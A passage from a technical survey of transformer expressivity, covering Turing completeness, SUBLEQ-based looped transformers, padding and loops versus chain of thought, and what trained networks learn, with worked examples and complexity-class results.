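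The results with unlimited precision depend more on the type of attention. Hard attention can put all its weight on one token in a text of any length, so changing that token can change the output completely. Softmax attention with bounded scores cannot do this as the text keeps growing.

A single softmax transformer may still simulate any Turing machine if its lead can shrink. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, by Jiang and colleagues (2026), is the only proof Brösamle and Eckstein know of in which the softmax transformer stays the same for all lengths. That transformer needs exponentially many tokens and precision proportional to the simulated running time. However, Qiao and colleagues list this proof among those limited to inputs of bounded length, and they leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision is Turing complete without other conditions.

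### Agents with external memory

A fixed transformer with a fixed context window can be part of an unlimited computation if another program stores the rest of the data. Cui and colleagues call this program a context manager and show that its rules determine what the whole system can compute.

If the manager replaces old text with a summary of fixed length, the system is a finite automaton. It reads the input once from left to right and can store only what fits in the window, so it can't check whether two long strings are equal. Brösamle and Eckstein's summaries avoid this limit because they grow with the simulated tape.

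A different manager stores the text in a queue outside the model, which reads only the first few tokens. After each step, the manager removes the first token and adds the model's new token at the end. The queue therefore never grows longer than the input, which limits the system to what a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the input. The system can do everything such a machine can, even if the model reads only two tokens at a time. According to Cui and colleagues, Schuurmans and colleagues proved in 2024 that allowing up to two new tokens per step makes such a system Turing complete.

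If the manager can run arbitrary programs, the system is Turing complete whatever the transformer does, so a meaningful result has to restrict the tools around the model. Qiao and colleagues build an agent from two finite-precision transformers, a memory and four simple tools that run in linear time. One transformer decides whether to continue, and the other computes the simulated machine's next step. The tools pass information between the transformers and the memory, check whether to stop, and extract the answer. Because the tools are the same for every simulated machine, the transformers must encode the machine's rules.

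For each Turing machine, some such agent gives the same output whenever the machine halts, and it needs at most one more round than the machine takes steps. The transformers' depth is constant, and their width and precision depend on the machine's numbers of states and symbols, not on the input length. As with Chung and Siegelmann's growing memory modules, a neural network implements the rule table and something outside it serves as the tape.

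Qiao and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. The single model answered in one response, which could include its reasoning. In the agent, a language model chose the next operation and computed its result, while simple tools fetched the two numbers and put the result back into the expression. With GLM4.5-air, the agent raised accuracy from 72.9% to 83.4%. At 30 operations, the agent's lead was 35 percentage points with GLM4.5-air, and 23 and 18 points with the smaller models Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

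The agent did not always do better on short expressions, where its extra calls gave it more chances to make a mistake. With GLM4.5-air, it reduced mathematical errors from 341 to 126, but failures from cut-off or badly formatted output rose from 11 to 90. These expressions are far too short for the impossibility theorems to explain the single model's errors. The experiment shows the practical benefit of storing intermediate results outside the model and giving it one small operation at a time.

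## Looped transformers that run a program given in the input

The agents built by Qiao and colleagues need different transformers for each Turing machine, because the weights contain the machine's rules. Most of the tape simulations also store the rules in the weights. An ordinary computer has a fixed processor and reads its program from memory. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) presents a looped transformer that works similarly. Its weights encode a processor, and its input contains both the program and the data, so a user can run a different program by changing only the input.

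A network that simulates a universal Turing machine also takes its program from the input, but it has to move along the tape one square at a time, whereas the looped transformer can access any memory location directly.

### One instruction per pass

The input is a matrix with n columns, one for each position, and three parts. The commands section holds the program, with one instruction per column. The memory holds one number per column. The scratchpad holds the data the transformer is working on, including a program counter that marks the next instruction. There is no causal mask, so every column can attend to every other column.

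Each column also contains its own column number in binary, with −1 in place of 0. With 16 columns, numbered from 0 to 15, column 12 has the code (1, 1, −1, −1). The codes serve as addresses. An instruction consists of the codes of the columns it refers to, and the program counter is the code of an instruction's column. The dot product of a code with itself is log₂ n, where n is the number of columns, or 4 here. Every bit in which two codes differ lowers the product by 2, so a lookup for column 12 scores 4 at column 12 and at most 2 at any other column.

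In one pass through its layers, the transformer carries out one instruction:

1. Attention finds the column that matches the program counter and copies its instruction into the scratchpad.
2. Two attention heads copy the two numbers that the instruction refers to.
3. Feed-forward layers compute the result.
4. Attention copies the result back into memory.
5. Feed-forward layers set the program counter to the next instruction, or to another one if the program jumps.

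The output matrix has the same layout as the input, so the same layers can process it again.

### Adding 3 and 5 by subtraction

The simplest version of the processor has only one instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c), short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It subtracts the number in column a from the number in column b and stores the result in column b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to the instruction in column c. Otherwise, it continues with the next instruction.

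There is no instruction for addition, but subtracting −3 adds 3. Suppose that column 6 holds the number 3, column 7 holds the number 5, and column 8 holds 0 as workspace. The program starts in column 12:

| Pass | Instruction | Subtraction | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Column 12: SUBLEQ(6, 8, 13) | 0 − 3 = −3, stored in column 8 | Jump to column 13 |
| 2 | Column 13: SUBLEQ(8, 7, 14) | 5 − (−3) = 8, stored in column 7 | Continue to column 14 |
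| 3 | Column 14: SUBLEQ(8, 8, 15) | −3 − (−3) = 0, stored in column 8 | Jump to column 15 |

The sum is ready after the second pass, and the third pass clears the workspace. Every jump in this program leads to the next column, so the program runs the same instructions whether or not it takes a branch.

Column 15 contains the instruction that ends the program, SUBLEQ(1, 2, 15). Column 1 holds 0 and column 2 holds −1, so the instruction subtracts 0 from −1, gets a negative result and jumps to itself. Further passes leave the matrix unchanged.

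The transformer subtracts in binary. With five bits, −3 is 11101 in two's complement, the usual computer format for negative numbers. To subtract it from 5, the feed-forward layers flip its bits to get 00010, add 1 to get 00011, and then add 00101 (5) to get 01000, or 8. One hidden layer is enough for each addition because each bit of the sum depends on the weighted total of the input bits up to that place, which includes any carry.

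To decide whether to jump, the transformer needs a flag f that is 1 if the result is zero or negative. If the result has the bits b₁ to b_N, each −1 or 1, with the sign in b_N, then

f = ReLU(b_N) + ReLU(1 − N − (b₁ + … + b_N)).

The first term is 1 for a negative number. The second is 1 only if all the bits are −1, which represents zero. (The formula that Giannou and colleagues print has 1 + N instead of 1 − N, which can't be right, because the second term would then be positive for every number.) If p is the code of the next column and p_c is the code of the jump target, the new program counter is

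2 ReLU(p − f) + 2 ReLU(p_c − (1 − f)) − 1,

applied to each bit separately. For f = 1, the first term is 0 and the rest equals p_c. For f = 0, the second term is 0 and the rest equals p. Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network uses the same trick to choose between stack operations.

### What the processor can compute

The block has nine layers with two heads. Adding 3 and 5 takes three passes through the block, or 27 layers in sequence, and a run of a million instructions takes nine million layers. Every pass uses the same nine layers of weights.

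Giannou and colleagues prove that SUBLEQ programs can simulate every counter machine, and counter machines can simulate every Turing machine. A counter machine has two kinds of instruction. The first adds 1 to a counter, which takes one SUBLEQ instruction that subtracts −1. The second subtracts 1 from a counter, or jumps if the counter is at 0, and takes five SUBLEQ instructions.

For Turing completeness, the matrix must also gain columns as the memory grows. Columns are easy to add because they all use the same weights, but more columns require longer addresses. The vectors and weight matrices grow in proportion to log n plus the number of bits in each stored number.

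### Copying with softmax attention

The design uses softmax attention, which cannot copy a single column exactly. The scratchpad's query matches both the target column and the scratchpad column itself, because both keys contain the same address. Attention therefore splits its weight about equally between the two. If the scratchpad holds 7 and the target holds 3, attention returns their average, 5. A feed-forward layer then doubles the average and subtracts the scratchpad's old content, which gives 2 · 5 − 7 = 3.

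Writing to memory copies a value from the scratchpad in the same way. The memory column also receives the average, 5, and its content changes from 3 to 2 · 5 − 3 = 7, the value in the scratchpad. A bit in each column marks whether it belongs to the scratchpad, so the feed-forward layer changes only the column being written to.

Softmax also leaks a little weight to all the other columns. Giannou and colleagues multiply the scores by a constant λ and show that

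λ ≥ ln(n³/ε)

keeps the error of a copy below ε. For an error of 0.01, λ has to be about 25 with a thousand columns and about 46 with a million.

Small errors could still add up over many passes. In the SUBLEQ processor, every correct entry is −1, 0 or 1, so the last layer can remove the errors with a staircase function made of four ReLU terms, which has flat steps around those three values. If the error is at most 0.1, for instance, 0.93 becomes exactly 1 and 0.04 becomes exactly 0. Each pass then starts from exact values, so the error does not limit how long the program can run.

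### FLEQ and numerical programs

Programs that use only subtraction get very long. Giannou and colleagues therefore generalise SUBLEQ to FLEQ, whose main part is

mem[c] = f_m(mem[a], mem[b]); if mem[flag] ≤ 0, go to instruction p.

Here mem[a] is the content of memory location a, which can now be a whole matrix spread over several columns. The number m selects one of several functions built into the transformer, each with its own attention heads and its own part of the scratchpad. The transformer copies the operands to function m's part of the scratchpad, applies that function's layers to them, and copies the result back to memory. The transformer has nine layers plus as many as the deepest function needs, so adding a function no deeper than that one makes the network wider but not deeper.

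One of these functions is matrix multiplication. Attention already computes dot products, which are the entries of a matrix product, but softmax turns them into exponentials. When c is small, e^(cx) is close to 1 + cx, so subtracting 1 and dividing by c approximately recovers x. For x = 3 and c = 0.001, this gives about 3.0045. A large constant among the scores keeps the softmax denominator nearly fixed, so a two-layer function with one head can recover the product to any desired accuracy. Giannou and colleagues approximate other functions, such as square roots and 1/x, by sums of sigmoids. More attention heads allow more sigmoids and a smaller error.

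With these functions, a short program can invert a matrix A by Newton's method, which repeats the update

X ← X(2I − AX),

where I is the identity matrix. If A is just the number 4 and X starts at 0.1, the next values are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499, which approach ¼. The program has nine lines. Six of them repeat, so each update takes six passes through the transformer.

Another program finds a matrix's dominant eigenvector by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix. Others train a linear model or a two-layer neural network by gradient descent on examples stored in memory. The program for linear models changes the addresses in its own instructions as it runs, so that they point to the next example.

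Giannou and colleagues say their transformer for matrix inversion, power iteration and gradient descent has 13 layers and one head. The single head is hard to reconcile with their detailed description of FLEQ, in which three heads read three memory locations at once.

The staircase function does not work for these programs because their memory can hold any real number, so errors accumulate. If the total error after T passes must stay below ε, each pass may add at most ε/T. For a million passes and a total error of 0.01, that is 10⁻⁸ per pass. Raising λ by ln T, or about 14 in this case, reduces the copying error by the required factor of T. But choosing λ requires knowing the number of passes in advance, whereas a SUBLEQ program can run for any length of time with the same λ.

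Giannou and colleagues suggest that large language models might use similar internal subroutines, but they advise caution because their constructions do not resemble how such models are trained. The constructions also do not show whether training finds weights of this kind.

### Looped feed-forward networks and graph algorithms

A processor of this kind does not need attention. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (Liang, Sha and colleagues, 2024) constructs a plain feed-forward network with 23 ReLU layers that can run SUBLEQ programs when looped. A single vector of n entries, rather than a set of columns, holds the program, the memory, the program counter and the registers. If n is 1,024, an address takes 10 bits and an instruction takes 30, so a program with 20 instructions leaves room for about 380 one-bit memory cells.

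Without attention, a network can still look up an address a by comparing it with every cell's address aᵢ at once. The neuron

ReLU(a · aᵢ − log₂ n + 1)

is 1 if the two addresses are the same and 0 otherwise. The drawback is that each cell needs its own neurons and weights. More memory therefore requires a larger weight matrix, while the transformer can use the same weights for every column and only needs longer addresses. For any fixed size, the looped feed-forward network is a recurrent network with finitely many states.

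Liang and colleagues report that a pass through their network takes time proportional to n log n, compared with n² for a looped transformer. The looped transformer takes n² time because every column attends to every other, but Giannou and colleagues had already noted that only the scratchpad columns need to read the whole input. This reduces the time to n times the length of a column, which grows like log n, so most of the advantage of Liang and colleagues' network disappears. Attention also has an advantage in approximating products of real numbers. According to Giannou and colleagues, a ReLU network needs a depth of about log(1/ε) to approximate x² with error ε, while their attention block needs only two layers. The SUBLEQ network avoids this problem by working with bits.

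Algorithms on graphs have to handle many connections, since a graph with 1,000 points can have up to a million one-way edges. *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2024) adds attention heads that interact directly with the graph. It proves that a looped transformer with these heads can simulate Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, breadth-first search, depth-first search, and Kosaraju's algorithm for finding groups of points that can all reach each other. The number of parameters does not depend on the size of the graph, although finite precision still limits the size of graph the network can handle correctly. The extra heads also allow Turing completeness at constant width, whereas the columns in the SUBLEQ design get longer as the memory grows.

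### A program written as a prompt

A language model generating text can only add tokens at the end, so it can't overwrite a memory column. It can still run a program given in its input if it records each step in the text it generates, as in the tape simulations. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Ask, and it shall be given* to prove that prompting is Turing complete. They construct one transformer of fixed size and show that every computable function has a prompt that makes the transformer compute it on every input.

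The prompt is a list of instructions for a machine with two tapes, A and B, whose cells contain 0 or 1. An instruction can move a head by one cell, write a bit, halt, or jump to another line if the scanned cell holds a particular bit. A program that flips the scanned bit on tape A, for example, has five lines:

- Line 0: if the bit is 1, go to line 3.
- Line 1: write 1.
- Line 2: halt.
- Line 3: write 0.
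- Line 4: halt.

The transformer's vocabulary has only 23 tokens, so it can't have a separate token for every line number. Instead, the prompt gives the length of each jump as a row of plus signs, or minus signs for a jump backwards. Leaving out the markers at either end of the program and the output after the halt, the tokens are:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A? + + + @ A1 # A0 # |
| Generated if the scanned bit is 1 | = + + + @ A0 # |
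| Generated if the scanned bit is 0 | / A1 # |

The token `A?` tests for a 1 on tape A, `=` records a jump, `/` records that a jump's condition was false, and `#` halts the program. From this log, the transformer can compute which line comes next, where each head is, and what is in the cell under it. It uses layer normalisation to cancel the denominators of attention averages, much as Merrill and Sabharwal do with the layer-norm hash.

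The input is also written as a log. A simple tokenizer lists the steps an imaginary program would have taken to write the input onto tape A and then jump back to line 0. It uses two cells for each input bit, so that two zeros can stand for a blank. The input 01 becomes 24 tokens, 11 for moving the head and writing the symbols and 13 for the jump. The tokenizer can't solve every problem itself, because it runs in linear time and some computable functions take much longer.

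Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier results on universal machines already imply that such a transformer exists, but their construction is more explicit, and they show that it is efficient. It simulates t steps of any two-tape machine using a number of tokens proportional to t, and machines with more tapes using about t log t tokens. In both cases, the precision grows only logarithmically. However, the constant factor depends on the program. A two-tape machine with ten states, not counting the halting state, becomes a list of 271 instructions, and each jump across most of the list takes over 200 tokens.

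The proof uses hard attention and exact arithmetic. Qiu and colleagues present their theorem as a theoretical basis for prompt engineering, but it covers only a transformer whose weights they designed as an interpreter. That transformer's prompts are machine code, and the theorem does not explain why an instruction in English works on a trained model.

### Testing an existing model rule by rule

Nobody designed commercial language models to be interpreters, so a claim that one is universal has to be supported by tests. In 2023, Dale Schuurmans showed that a language model with an external memory could simulate a universal Turing machine through prompting. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, consider that result weaker because the software around the model did part of the computation by parsing the model's output with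 regular expressions. In their version, the software only manages a queue.

The queue works like the one Cui and colleagues describe. The model reads the first two symbols of a string and adds one or two new ones at the end, and the software deletes the first symbol. This is a Lag system, a model of computation that Wang introduced in 1963. The simulated machine's state is not stored separately, so the symbols have to encode both the state and the tape's contents.

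Schuurmans and colleagues translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. Each rule gives the output for one pair of symbols. They then developed a single system prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They report that the model applied every rule correctly with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

Unlike in most tasks, a finite test can cover every case here, because every step of every computation applies one of the 2,027 rules. A model that passes the test can run any program for any number of steps, provided it always gives the same output for the same two symbols. If one answer in a million were wrong, a run of a billion steps would contain about a thousand errors, and each would stay in the string and affect later steps.

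The test shows that a trained model can serve as the rule table of a universal machine without changing its weights. It doesn't show that the model can carry out a long algorithm by itself, because the model is given at most two symbols of the computation at a time. An ordinary program with a 2,027-entry table could replace it.

Whether the model is "unaided", as Schuurmans and colleagues call it, also depends on what counts as part of it. They describe the queue as a generalisation of normal text generation, and the two are the same when the whole string fits in the context window. For longer strings, normal generation would put a new token directly after the text the model has just read, but the queue puts it at the end of the string, which may be millions of symbols away. They concede that this may seem peculiar for a model trained to predict the next token.

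## What additional loops buy, and how loops compare with generated tokens

The SUBLEQ processor needs one pass through its block for each instruction. Other looped transformers need far fewer passes for the same problem, because a single pass can do useful work at every position at once.

A constant number of loops can't take a network beyond TC0. If a block of nine layers runs a hundred times on every input, the result is a 900-layer network in which some layers share weights, and the TC0 limit applies to it as to any other 900-layer network. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* gives the general rule that r loops of a block translate into a circuit whose depth is proportional to r, so the loop count has to grow with the input length before the network can leave TC0.

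In 2018, Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, which applies the same weights repeatedly and uses a stopping rule that depends on the input. At every step, each position computes a halting score between 0 and 1. Once a position's scores add up to nearly 1, its vector stays fixed while the other positions continue. Dehghani and colleagues argued that the design is computationally universal if it has enough memory, because it can imitate the Neural GPU, an earlier architecture they took to be universal, when the number of steps equals the input length. But implementations usually set a fixed maximum number of steps, which gives the network a fixed depth again.

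### Composing 1,024 permutations in ten rounds

The loop count can grow very slowly with input length n and still make a difference. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that about log₂ n loops are enough to recognise every regular language, including the five-cup problem, which a fixed number of layers can't solve unless TC0 equals NC1.

Suppose the input is a list of 1,024 permutations, one at each position. All positions start active. In each round, every active position fetches the permutation stored at the nearest active position to its left and composes it with its own. Then every second active position becomes inactive.

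| Rounds completed | Active positions | Number active | Position 1,024 holds the composition of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, … | 1,024 | Permutation 1,024 alone |
| 1 | 2, 4, 6, … | 512 | 1,023 and 1,024 |
| 2 | 4, 8, 12, … | 256 | 1,021 to 1,024 |
| 3 | 8, 16, 24, … | 128 | 1,017 to 1,024 |
| 9 | 512 and 1,024 | 2 | 513 to 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 to 1,024 |

The feed-forward network composes two permutations by table lookup. Five cups have 120 permutations, so the table has 120 · 120 = 14,400 entries. In a general finite automaton, each symbol acts as a function from states to states, and the network composes these functions in the same way. An automaton with three states has at most 27 such functions.

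Most of the block's layers determine which positions stay active. For each position, the block counts the active positions up to and including it, and the position stays active if the count is even. Attention can only supply this count as a fraction, so the network uses the layer-norm hash to cancel the denominator. It then checks whether the count is even with a seven-layer procedure for dividing small integers.

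When the length isn't a power of two, some compositions are left without a partner, and an end marker collects them. With eleven symbols, symbol 11 is left over in the first round, the pair 9–10 in the second, and the group 1–8 last. Their sizes, 1, 2 and 8, are the powers of two in the binary expansion of 11. The marker adds each leftover group to the left of what it already holds, so it ends up with the composition of all eleven.

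The transformer repeats eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then applies nine final layers, for a total of 89 layers for 1,024 symbols and 169 for a million. Its weights are the same for every length, whereas the earlier logarithmic-depth construction by Liu and colleagues needed different weights for each. Because a residual connection only adds to a vector, results from one loop would interfere with the next. The block therefore has to clear its workspace by adding the negative of each old value.

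If the layers need not share weights, the number of the round can be part of each layer, and 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. By this formula, an ordinary 32-layer transformer is deep enough for 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers for 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and about 440,000, figures that leave out the rounding up to whole rounds.)

### Finding routes by doubling

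Directed connectivity also takes about log₂ n loops, where n is now the number of points in the graph. Let Bᵣ(i, j) be true if a route of at most 2ʳ edges leads from i to j. Any route of up to twice that length has a midpoint k, so

Bᵣ₊₁(i, j) is true exactly when Bᵣ(i, k) and Bᵣ(k, j) are both true for some k.

The transformer stores the values of B at the n² positions that list the graph's edges. It also has n³ blank padding tokens, one for each triple (i, k, j). Each loop has two layers. The first checks, for every triple, whether there are routes from i to k and from k to j. The second checks, for every pair (i, j), whether any midpoint k has both. Before the loops, 17 layers compute which pair or triple each position represents, and after them one layer reads the answer. A graph with 1,024 points takes ten loops, or 38 layers in total.

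It also takes more than a billion padding tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a depth of 80 is enough for graphs with 2.1 billion points, a size they describe as practically unbounded. Such a graph would need about 10²⁸ padding tokens, so padding would be a bigger obstacle than depth. Breadth-first search written out as a chain of thought takes far less total work, but the steps must run in sequence. If the graph with 1,024 points has a million edges, the chain has roughly ten million tokens.

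If TC0 and NC1 are different, a network with a fixed number of layers can recognise all regular languages only if its width grows faster than any polynomial, because polynomial growth in width or padding leaves it in TC0. Generating about log n tokens also leaves it in TC0, so log n loops can recognise regular languages that log n tokens can't. A chain of n + 1 tokens can recognise any regular language, but for 1,024 symbols that means 1,025 tokens instead of ten loops and a few final layers.

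### Padding and loops together

Padding tokens give a transformer more room, and loops give it more depth. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows exactly which problems transformers with average-hard attention can solve when they use both.

With a fixed number of layers and polynomially many padding tokens, transformers recognise exactly the languages in uniform TC0. The upper limit was already known, but Pfau and colleagues had left open whether padded transformers could reach all of it. The proof goes through logical formulas about positions in a string. Take the statement "every a has a b somewhere after it":

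for every i, if symbol i is an a, then for some j, j > i and symbol j is a b.

A formula with k variables needs nᵏ padding tokens for a string of n symbols. This formula has two variables, so a string of 100 symbols gets 10,000 padding tokens, one for each pair (i, j). Each token first checks whether j > i and symbol j is a b. It then averages the results over all tokens with the same i, and an average above 0 means that a suitable j exists. Another average, over i, checks the "for every". Each level of nesting takes one layer, so the number of layers depends on the formula and not on the string. To cover all of TC0, formulas also need a quantifier that means "for more than half of all pairs (i, j)", which attention can check by comparing an average with one half.

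The class TCᵈ contains the problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve with depth that grows like (log n)ᵈ, where n is the input length. For every d of at least 1, padded transformers with about (log n)ᵈ loops recognise exactly the languages in uniform TCᵈ. Together, these classes make up NC, the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time bounded by some fixed power of log n. For an input of a million symbols, log₂ n is about 20, so d = 1, 2 and 3 correspond to roughly 20, 400 and 8,000 loops.

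Merrill and Sabharwal prove this in stages, each of which uses the one before:

1. With a fixed number of layers, the transformer can carry out the simple translations that reduce one problem to another.
2. With about log n loops, it can solve directed connectivity. Since every problem in NL translates into directed connectivity, it can now solve all of NL.
3. NL includes everything that a program with logarithmic memory can decide, so the transformer can work out the description of the TCᵈ circuit for its input length.
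4. It then evaluates this circuit, whose depth sets the number of further loops.

One consequence is that two uniformity conditions for TCᵈ circuits are equivalent. Merrill and Sabharwal thought it might look suspicious to get a fact about circuits from an analysis of transformers, so they confirmed it with a separate, simpler proof.

Most complexity theorists believe that NC is smaller than P. If so, polylogarithmically many loops are not enough for the hardest problems in P, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, which can be nearly as deep as it is large. Transformers can solve every problem in P with polynomially long chains of thought, and looped transformers can do the same with polynomially many loops, for example by executing one instruction per loop. The two methods differ in how many steps they need.

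### Running a chain of thought inside a loop

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a chain of thought is a loop that produces one token per iteration. They prove that a looped transformer with a scratchpad can simulate T steps of a chain of thought with T loops.

A looped model can simulate T steps of chain of thought, most simply by starting with T blank positions after the input. In each loop, the block applies the original model's layers, finds the highest-scoring next token, and writes that token's vector into the next blank. After T loops, the blanks contain the whole chain. T loops can therefore compute anything that T generated tokens can, provided the original model always picks its most likely token.

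Simulating a chain of thought with loops can take much more computation than generating the chain. Suppose the input and the chain each have 1,000 tokens. The original model stores its keys and values, so it processes each of the 2,000 positions only once. A looped model that recomputes every position in each of its 1,000 loops processes two million. Nearly all of this work is wasted, because each loop adds only one token.

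A loop makes better use of its positions when it can compute something new at many of them. Saunshi and colleagues show that a single layer, looped about log n times, can compose n elements of a group. They also show how to convert a network with many layers but only a few distinct ones into a slightly larger looped network. With this conversion, one looped layer can start at the last letter of a text, find that letter's previous occurrence, move to the letter after it, and repeat this p times. A chain of thought could write down one hop per token, while the looped layer solves the problem in close to the smallest possible depth.

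### Depth and size of a computation

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares chain of thought with looped transformers on computation graphs. Each point is an input or an operation, and edges lead from each point to the operations that use its value. The graph's size is the number of points, and its depth is the length of the longest path. A chain of thought evaluates the graph one point at a time, so its length is proportional to the size. A looped transformer evaluates all the points on a level at once, so its loop count is proportional to the depth.

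The edit-distance table for two words of 100 letters, for example, takes about 10,000 tokens or about 199 loops, ignoring constant factors. If every operation needs the result of the one before, the computation's depth equals its size, and loops have no advantage.

The looped transformer is faster but needs a larger network. In Xu and Sato's construction, a single vector holds the results of all the operations, so the number of parameters grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Chain of thought stores its results in the generated text, so its network doesn't need to grow in this way. Both constructions also allow a different network for each input length.

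With vectors of polynomial length and logarithmic precision, about (log n)ᵈ loops again give exactly TCᵈ, but without a uniformity condition. Constant precision gives ACᵈ instead, whose circuits have the same depth but no threshold gates. The loss of power is limited, because AC¹ already contains all of TC⁰.

A chain of (log n)ᵈ tokens can solve only problems in TCᵈ⁻¹. To prove this, Xu and Sato cut the chain into blocks of log n tokens. A constant-depth circuit can simulate each block, so a circuit of depth about (log n)ᵈ⁻¹ can simulate the whole chain. For an input of a million symbols, log n is about 20, so a chain of (log n)², or 400, tokens splits into 20 blocks of 20. If TCᵈ⁻¹ is smaller than TCᵈ, which nobody has proved, then (log n)ᵈ loops can solve problems that (log n)ᵈ tokens can't.

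Xu and Sato prove the same results for Coconut (chain of continuous thought), a method Hao and colleagues published in 2025. Like a chain of thought, Coconut extends the sequence one position at a time, but it feeds the model's last hidden vector back as the next input without converting it to a token. Coconut has the same power as looping in these results, so the gap comes from the small amount of information in a token, not from working one position at a time.

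Xu and Sato compare the number of loops with the number of generated tokens, even though each loop recomputes the whole text, because they argue that a loop and a token take about the same time. When a model generates a token, the hardware spends most of its time fetching stored keys and values from memory while its processors sit idle. A loop uses those processors for its extra computation. Their argument is plausible for short inputs, but on a long text, or with a billion padding tokens, the arithmetic would take up most of the time.

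### What sampled tokens add

All these comparisons assume that the model always picks the most likely token. If it samples tokens instead, a chain of thought can run a randomised algorithm. Loops in this comparison are deterministic, so a looped model can use randomness only when it samples the tokens of its answer.

Xu and Sato look for an advantage in approximate counting. Consider the formula

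(x and y) or (not x and z).

Four of the eight ways to assign true or false to x, y and z satisfy it. As far as anyone knows, counting the exact number of solutions to long formulas of this type is intractable, but a randomised algorithm can estimate the number to within any chosen percentage, with a small chance of failure. A model can carry out this algorithm by writing random assignments into its chain and checking them. Nobody knows a deterministic algorithm with the same guarantee.

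A sampled chain of thought has the same advantage when the model has to produce a random solution, with every solution equally likely. In two of the four solutions above, x is true, so if the model writes the value of x first, that token has to be "true" with probability ½. To get each token's probability right, the model has to estimate a ratio of two solution counts. A sampled chain of thought can do this before each token of the answer, while deterministic loops would need a deterministic method of approximate counting.

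The separation therefore depends on the assumption that some approximate counting problems have efficient randomised algorithms but no efficient deterministic ones. This assumption is less safe than TC0 ≠ NC1, because many complexity theorists expect that a deterministic program can replace any efficient randomised one with only a polynomial slowdown. The usual strong form of that conjecture would make the assumption false. The separation also requires that one program can construct the networks for all input lengths, because a network built for a single length could store a list of random choices that works for every input of that length. Filling some of the loop's padding positions with random bits would be a simpler way to remove the difference.

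For problems like the formula above, though, the only known methods use randomness, and sampled tokens supply it without any change to the model.

### Folding several steps into one token

Loops can also shorten a chain of thought without speeding up the computation. Li and Wang's simulation with many queues generates one token per queue step. Zhou and Lu modify it so that a shared block runs L times for each token and carries out one queue step each time, so the model outputs only every L-th state.

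The difficulty is in reading the queues. At each step, the machine needs the oldest symbol in a queue, which it added some fixed number of steps ago. But when the block runs for the second time at some position, attention can only read what the second run stored at earlier positions, and likewise for every other run. The next table shows where symbols 0 to 11 of a queue end up when L is 3:

| Position | Stored for the first run | Stored for the second run | Stored for the third run |
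|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

Suppose the queue holds seven symbols. When the newest is symbol 11, the oldest is symbol 5, which stands two rows higher in the same column. The same is true of 10 and 4, and of 9 and 3. A head that looks back two positions therefore always finds the right symbol, and a window of three positions is enough. If the queue held eight symbols, the oldest would be 4 when the newest was 11, and the third run couldn't read it. So every queue length has to be one more than a multiple of L, and Zhou and Lu adjust the queues to fit.

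L also has an upper limit. If a queue held between two and L symbols, its oldest symbol would always be in the wrong column. When the simulation uses k levels of queues for a machine with s tape cells, the shortest queues have about s^(1/k) cells, so L can grow at most in proportion to s^(1/k).

Within that limit, the window and the number of generated tokens both shrink by a factor of L. Here are the figures for a million cells and two levels of queues, leaving out constant factors:

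| Resource | L = 1 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens per machine step | 1,000 | 1 |
| Positions in the window | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs of the block per machine step | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stored queue entries | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The serial work and the total memory stay the same, but each position stores 1,000 entries instead of one. The learned weights and their precision don't depend on L or on the input length, but the positional encoding does, as in Li and Wang's construction.

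Zhou and Lu assume that the stored entries already contain the input when generation begins. In the example with L = 3, position 0 must start with symbols 0, 1 and 2 in its three columns, and position 1 with symbols 3, 4 and 5. An ordinary prompt puts one symbol at each position, so a million symbols would take up a million positions instead of 1,000. Zhou and Lu don't prove that the transformer could fill the table by reading a prompt, and their bounds don't include the computation needed to do so.

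At L = 1,000, a reader of the generated text sees only one machine state in a thousand, so the length of a chain doesn't necessarily indicate how much serial computation produced it. Zhou and Lu suspect that such a model would be hard to train, because next-token prediction provides no target for the 999 states in between.

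## What trained networks learn to do with repetition

In the constructions so far, researchers choose the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit examples, and it may end up nowhere near a construction. When a trained network fails at a task that a network of its kind can do in theory, there are three possible explanations:

- *No suitable weights exist.* The proof may assume more precision, more layers or more loops than the network has.
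- *Training does not find the weights.* The network may learn a rule that works only on inputs like its examples, or it may fail to fit even those.
- *Errors accumulate.* The network may have learned the right step but occasionally get it wrong, so long runs fail.

### Recurrent networks and the Chomsky hierarchy

Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, so in principle recurrent networks can learn any computable task. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang et al., 2022) tested what they learn in practice. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them, with regular languages at the bottom and context-free languages one level up.

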